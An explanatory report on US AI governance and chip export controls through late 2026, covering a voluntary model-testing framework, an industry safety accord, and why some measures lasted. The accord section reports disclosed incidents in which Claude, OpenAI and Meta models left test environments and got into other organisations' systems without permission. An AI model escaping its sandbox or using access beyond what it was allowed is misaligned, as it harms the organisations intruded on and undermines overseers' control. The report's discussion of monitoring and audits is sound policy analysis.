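In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of AI models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials had argued for months over how to respond to the cyber risks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Trump withdrew an early version of an executive order because of concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

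He signed a voluntary version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design a framework with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
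3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their software.

A developer can decline at any step. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for new models.

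Biden's officials had used the amount of training computation to decide which models to monitor. Companies can calculate that amount themselves, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The NSA's tests measure danger more directly, though only for cyber attacks, and developers cannot work out the results without asking.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but it did not publish the document, the testing measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 9 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), when a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump asking him to release it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, because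 they could show attackers what to look for. It is harder to see why the rules for participating companies should be secret, and without them outsiders cannot judge whether the tests affect a model's release.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

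The signatories promised four layers of control:

- **Monitoring.** Each company checks its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** This team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
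- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The promise about hacking followed incidents involving AI companies' own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Biden's 2023 definition had included models acting outside human control, which Lutnick's 2025 list omitted, but by September 2026 the White House was asking companies to guard against them.

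The accord's list of threats resembles CAISI's, but its stated reasons go beyond national security. In passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories describe safety as each company's own responsibility and a way to build trust with customers and the public.

The accord is entirely voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps", but did not commit to supporting a law.

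The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The differences from Biden's proposed reporting rule and from the June framework are large:

| | Reporting rule proposed in 2024 | Testing framework of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that pass a secret threshold for cyber abilities | Signatories' frontier models |
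| What the company does | Reports its plans, security and test results | Gives the government up to 30 days' early access | Sets up controls and hires an auditor |
| Who receives the results | BIS | The NSA and other agencies | The company's own board |
| Binding | Yes, if BIS had made it final | No | No |

On 3 December the White House and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

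The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Until the standards are set, auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures but have no agreed way to judge whether those procedures are good enough. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing a date, though a company that missed one would embarrass itself in front of a president who controls its federal contracts.

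Trump has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The report should arrive around the beginning of February, just after the deadline for the companies' minimum standards.

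## Comparing the cases: does the security justification explain what lasted?

The main measures from 2018 to December 2026, with what happened to each at the changes of party in January 2021 and January 2025 and afterwards, are:

| Measure | Created by | Legal form | Target | At the change of party | Later outcome | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA (2018) | Congress, Trump | Statute | Exporters | Kept twice | Kept | No one |
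| ZTE ban (2018) | Trump | Order against one company | China | Ended earlier | Traded after three months | Trump |
| Huawei listing and chip rule (2019–20) | Trump | Entity List, BIS rule | China | Kept twice | Tightened | Biden, Trump |
| SMIC listing (2020) | Trump | Entity List | China | Kept twice | Kept | No one |
| Order on foreign cloud customers (January 2021) | Trump | Emergency-power order | American cloud providers | Kept twice | Rule proposed, never final | No one |
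| Chip and equipment controls (2022–24) | Biden | BIS rules | Mainly China | Kept | Partly tightened; H200 reviews relaxed for payment | Trump |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology (2023) | Biden | Emergency-power order, Treasury rule | American investors | Kept | Written into statute | Congress, Trump |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Biden | Executive order | American developers, agencies | Repealed on the first day | None | Trump |
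| AI Safety Institute (2023) | Biden | Office without a statute | American developers | Kept | Renamed | Trump |
| Rules for agencies' own AI (2024) | Biden | Budget office memorandum | Federal agencies | Replaced within three months | Much of the substance kept | Trump |
| DNA screening (2024) | Biden | Condition on grants | Researchers, DNA suppliers | Rewrite ordered within four months | Uncertain | Trump |
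| Reports on large training runs (2024) | Biden | Proposed BIS rule | American developers | Not yet final | Never final | No one |
| National security memorandum on AI (2024) | Biden | Presidential memorandum | Security agencies | Kept | Replaced in June 2026 | Trump |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Biden | BIS rule | Nearly all countries | Unenforced within four months | Mostly repealed | Trump |
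| Foundry rule (January 2025) | Biden | BIS rule | Chip factories | Kept | Tightened | Trump |
| H20 licence requirement (April 2025) | Trump | Letter to a company | China | None yet | Relaxed for payment | Trump |
| Chip-design software letters (May 2025) | Trump | Letters to companies | China | None yet | Traded after 40 days | Trump |
| Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Trump | BIS rule | Listed companies' subsidiaries | None yet | Traded and suspended after six weeks | Trump |
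| Voluntary model testing (June 2026) | Trump | Executive order | American developers | None yet | In force | No one |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Trump, six companies | Pledge | American developers | None yet | In force | No one |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Trump | BIS rule | Chinese users of foreign data centres | None yet | In force | No one |

Biden inherited four of Trump's measures in January 2021 and kept them all. Trump has cancelled, suspended, relaxed or replaced ten measures in his two terms.

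Four of those ten reversals came within four months of the change of party in January 2025. They affected the AI executive order, the rules for agencies' own AI, DNA screening and the AI Diffusion Rule. In another four, Trump dropped or relaxed controls he had imposed himself: the ZTE ban, the H20 requirement, the software letters and the Affiliates Rule. In the remaining two, well into his second term, he relaxed Biden's H200 reviews and replaced Biden's national security memorandum. The count depends partly on judgement, since the new rules for agencies resemble the old ones and Nvidia still needed a licence for every H20 it sold to China.

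Export controls were reversed more often by the president who imposed them than by a successor. Trump reversed four of his own, none of which lasted longer than about four months, and two of Biden's. Outside export control, all four reversals were of Biden's measures.

### The security justification

The October 2022 chip controls are the best evidence that a security justification protects a policy. Trump left them in place on the day he revoked Biden's AI order, and his officials continued to defend them as Biden's officials had. The AI Diffusion Rule fits this explanation least well. BIS issued it under the same statute and cited weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, but Trump's officials stopped enforcing it within four months.

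Political scientists have long debated whether presidents have a freer hand in security matters. Wildavsky (1966), in *The Two Presidencies*, argued that presidents are more successful in defence and foreign policy than in domestic affairs. Between 1948 and 1964, Congress enacted 65 per cent of presidents' foreign policy proposals and 40 per cent of their domestic ones.

Scores of later studies of votes in Congress failed to confirm the gap, and Wildavsky came to see his thesis as a product of the shared outlook of the 1950s. *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* (Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis, 2008) argued that these votes were a poor test because Congress leaves many foreign policy decisions to the president and votes only on the rest. The paper examined annual spending instead, because Congress cannot easily hand that over. From 1969 to 2000, the budget changes presidents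 requested were about 8 percentage points closer to what Congress enacted for foreign and defence agencies than for domestic ones, or $80 million for an agency with a $1 billion budget.

This research measures how often presidents get their way, not how long their policies last. A president who can impose a control without Congress can also drop it alone. The thesis therefore fits Trump's reversals of his own controls better than continuity between parties.

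Part of Wildavsky's reasoning also fits chip controls poorly. He thought presidents did well in foreign policy partly because few organised interest groups worked on it, but Nvidia is a large and determined interest group.

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who study how leaders turn issues into security threats, gives another reason to doubt that a security label makes policy last. The school treats the label as a "speech act", a statement that changes the situation, as "I do" does at a wedding (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). Its founders, Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, hold that the act succeeds when a political community comes to see an existential threat, which lets leaders call for "urgent and exceptional measures" (quoted in Stritzel, 2007). In an earlier book, Buzan and his co-authors wrote of emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted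 in E-International Relations, *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from rulemaking procedures that would otherwise bind it. Those procedures also slow down repeals, so the exemption meant BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule as quickly as it had imposed it. When BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, it classified the notice as "not significant" under the order that governs White House review of regulations.

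The theory explains less about controls that officials never announced. BIS sent the software letters privately, so it had no public audience to persuade. Some scholars doubt more generally how much the theory explains, according to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*.

### The target

The Diffusion Rule makes it easier than usual to compare targets, because BIS covered many of them in one document with one set of reasons. When BIS repealed most of the rule, it dropped the limits on friendly countries but restored the older licence requirement for China and other countries of concern. The target can explain why some parts lasted and others did not, but the shared reasons cannot.

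The Affiliates Rule fits this explanation worst. It mainly affected Chinese companies, but Trump suspended it within six weeks. Being aimed at China seems to have protected controls when a new party took over, but much less once Trump was negotiating with Xi.

### Legal form and timing

BIS published the foundry rule three days after the Diffusion Rule, under the same statute. Foundries had to comply within weeks, and the foundry rule survived and became stricter, while Kessler stopped the Diffusion Rule before most of its requirements had started. The reporting rule for large training runs was still only a proposal, so Trump's officials could abandon it by not finalizing it.

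Timing does not fully explain why the foundry rule lasted, since it was also aimed at keeping chips from Huawei and gave foreign governments less to object to. The AI Safety Institute fits worst. It had no statute behind it, and Lutnick could have closed it, but he kept it under a new name.

Research on executive orders suggests that the circumstances in which a president acts play a limited role in how long an order lasts. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Thrower studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, using survival analysis, a method for estimating what makes things last. She argued that an order's duration depends both on fixed features, such as the conditions under which it was issued, and on the politics of later years. Orders issued during conflict with Congress lasted longer, which Thrower attributes to higher quality and wider agreement in *Executive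 Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 orders whose revocation was credited to the wrong president. Their first results were broadly similar to Thrower's, but they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or negligible by changing which other factors they included. Disagreement between the president who issued an order and the sitting president was the most reliable predictor of revocation.

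The paper's statistical model also gives a rough estimate of how much a foreign policy label protected an order, and the effect was modest at best. The odds that the next president would revoke an order were about 12 per cent lower if it concerned foreign policy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without Franklin Roosevelt's orders, the difference grew to about 23 per cent and was unlikely to be due to chance.

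Lowande and Poznansky also found that orders that release, move or reassign government property or staff were harder to undo, and that presidents revoked them less often. They sorted many of the orders by title, counting those about "imposing sanctions" as hard to reverse and those about the "continuation of export control regulations" as easy.

Their idea implies that a short period of leniency on chip exports can have longer effects than a long period of restriction, provided that the chips arrive. A control lasts only while officials apply it. If BIS lets Nvidia ship a processor to China and reverses the decision a month later, it can refuse the next order but cannot get the first one back.

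None of these studies covers BIS rules directly, and few of the measures since 2018 were executive orders. The closest match is Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked as soon as he could. That fits the finding about disagreement between presidents.

### Opposition from companies and allies

The Diffusion Rule drew wider opposition than any other export control. Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft and the European Commission all criticised it. Of all the controls, it gives the most support to the view that lobbying decides which ones last.

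Trump's refusal to allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China is the hardest case to explain by industry influence, because Nvidia asked for permission repeatedly and Huang had direct access to him. The remote-access rule is also hard to explain that way, though it is only weeks old. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that the Commerce Department resisted it "to the bitter end" and that the White House forced the department to publish it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*.

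Organised interests could also help a policy last. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to argue that a president's order can endure if it sets off a feedback loop that softens the opposition. The chip controls have done little to soften opposition from Nvidia, which kept lobbying to loosen them. Some of the companies that most clearly benefit commercially are Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which have no influence in Washington. American AI developers that compete with Chinese ones also gain, and Anthropic has supported tighter limits, but such companies depend on Nvidia for chips and may not want to fight it.

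### Value as a bargaining chip

China suspended its newest rare earth controls in direct return for Trump's suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the second suspension beyond the need to continue the first. The new end date, January 10, 2027, matched the end of the trade truce.

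Huawei fits worst, because BIS tightened restrictions on the company within two months after Trump discussed it with Xi in 2019. China would also have gained far more if the US had ended the 2022 chip thresholds than it did from a pause in the Affiliates Rule, but the published American commitments in 2025 did not include the thresholds.

Trump may have chosen recent controls to trade away because he lost little by lifting them. Lifting the ZTE ban, the software letters or the Affiliates Rule returned American companies and officials to rules they had worked under weeks or months before. Lifting the 2022 controls would have changed a settled policy, and many Republicans in Congress would have objected.

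This would also explain why measures that looked equally serious on paper fared so differently. A control that BIS has enforced for several years has users, allied counterparts and defenders in Congress, while a new one has few of these and may be more useful to the president as a concession.

### A steady trend or a president's discretion

Some analysts think the reversals distract from a consistent policy. Morrison Foerster calls the long-term trend since October 2022 "clear", despite the interruptions. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's fundamental choice to compete strategically with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

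Others see the president's freedom to act as the main source of instability. Dechert describes export controls as "closely intertwined" with trade and national security policy. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" because Beijing knows that divisions within the administration are behind the latest curbs. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that Beijing sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

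Trump described the division between Bessent and Lutnick, saying that one wanted friendly relations with Beijing and the other wanted a "blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. On 20 November he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, and also that he would accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The present rules would allow either policy.

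The two views partly address different things. The published rules have mostly become stricter since 2022, which supports Morrison Foerster. But McGuire called the November 2026 rule the "first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that even the new rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

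The trend is a reasonable guide to what the law will be in 2028, but predicting how many chips Chinese companies will be able to use requires guessing what the president and a few officials will decide.

### How much the cases can prove

The evidence for any explanation is thin. The presidency has changed party only twice in this period, and Biden inherited too few measures in January 2021 to test much.

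Trump made all ten reversals, and he is an unusual president. When he first took office in 2017, he revoked eleven of Obama's executive orders and amended two, according to *Between Two Fires*. On his first day back in 2025, he cancelled 78 Biden-era actions in one document. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 78 include more than executive orders, but they suggest a typical successor might have kept more of Biden's AI measures.

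The same study gives some reason to expect fewer reversals after January 2027. It finds that from 1955 to 2013 presidents were less likely to change orders when they faced an opposing Congress or high public disapproval. Chip policy may be an exception, because *Revisiting the Two Presidencies* finds that presidents use executive orders differently in foreign and domestic policy. Canes-Wrone and her co-authors cite 2005 research in which the president's share of seats in Congress affected the number of domestic orders but not of foreign ones.

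The effect of the reasons officials gave cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between the policies. ECRA is a national security and foreign policy law, so BIS defends nearly every export control in those terms, including the ones Trump gave up. Measures outside export control usually had different justifications, but they also had different targets and legal forms. It is therefore impossible to say how long Biden's AI order would have lasted if he had called it a China policy.

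The renaming of the AI Safety Institute comes closest to an experiment, because Lutnick changed the office's stated purpose towards security and left most of its testing in place. The new justification may have saved the office, but it is equally possible that Lutnick had already decided to keep the office and wanted a description that Republicans would accept.

Officials also choose which measures to create. Biden's staff knew in January 2025 that Trump would take over, and they may have put their most ambitious ideas into rules that a successor was likely to drop. The controls from Trump's second term have not yet faced a change of party in the White House, which could next happen in January 2029.

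### What lasted in substance

The most durable part of the policy was the refusal to sell China the strongest chips and the machines to make them. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence for a Blackwell processor, and no administration has removed the Huawei or SMIC listings.

The conditions on how buyers and developers should protect powerful AI were much less durable. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's security guidelines for data centres and its control on model weights without enforcing them, and it never made the proposed reports on training runs compulsory.

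Some security conditions returned in narrower form. An exporter of H200s must describe how the Chinese buyer will secure the site, and the remote-access rule requires suppliers to ask data centres who their customers are. These conditions are meant to keep computing power from particular users, and a company in France or the United States can train a model of any size without meeting them.

Many of the safety requirements in Biden's policy were in the measures that applied to friendly countries and American companies. Those measures had the most opponents and restricted China the least, so they were the easiest to drop. The remaining policy controls who may have the chips but sets very few rules about what they may build with them.

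### Do the controls make AI safer?

Supporters of chip controls on safety grounds argue that governments have fewer developers to watch when fewer places have enough computing power. The November 2026 rule limits access in this way by requiring foreign data centres to get a licence before renting Chinese customers enough chips to train a leading model. A lead over China could also give American laboratories time to test a model thoroughly without being overtaken. If a model can help design biological weapons, preventing a rival's armed forces from getting the means to train it is itself a safety measure.

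Critics answer that a lead makes AI safer only if companies use it to be more cautious, which no federal law requires American laboratories to do. Since January 2025, the government has kept the restrictions on China but replaced its plans for compulsory reporting at home with voluntary testing and pledges, so a laboratory with a comfortable lead is free to use it to go faster.

The controls may also speed up a race by pushing China to build its own chips, which Washington could not count or license. Trump made a version of this argument on 20 November to defend chip sales: "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." But the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, so it probably would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway. American controls may still have made it move faster.

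Another objection is that treating AI as a contest between rivals makes it harder to agree on common limits. The Copenhagen School has a similar worry about security labels in general, and its founders think it is usually better to return an issue to ordinary politics. Such a policy can add to the tension, as when the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule.

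Still, the rule did not prevent the two governments from talking about AI. Four days after BIS issued it, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", saying that super intelligence, his term for AI, might be "too super". NDTV reported that China's account of the summit also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump gave no details or timetable, so it is too early to say whether the controls will make an actual agreement harder to reach.

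Chip controls might even help to get safety commitments that inspectors can check. A president who can trade a control for rare earths could also offer to relax chip limits in return for such commitments, though he would have less to offer if he had already allowed the chips to be sold.
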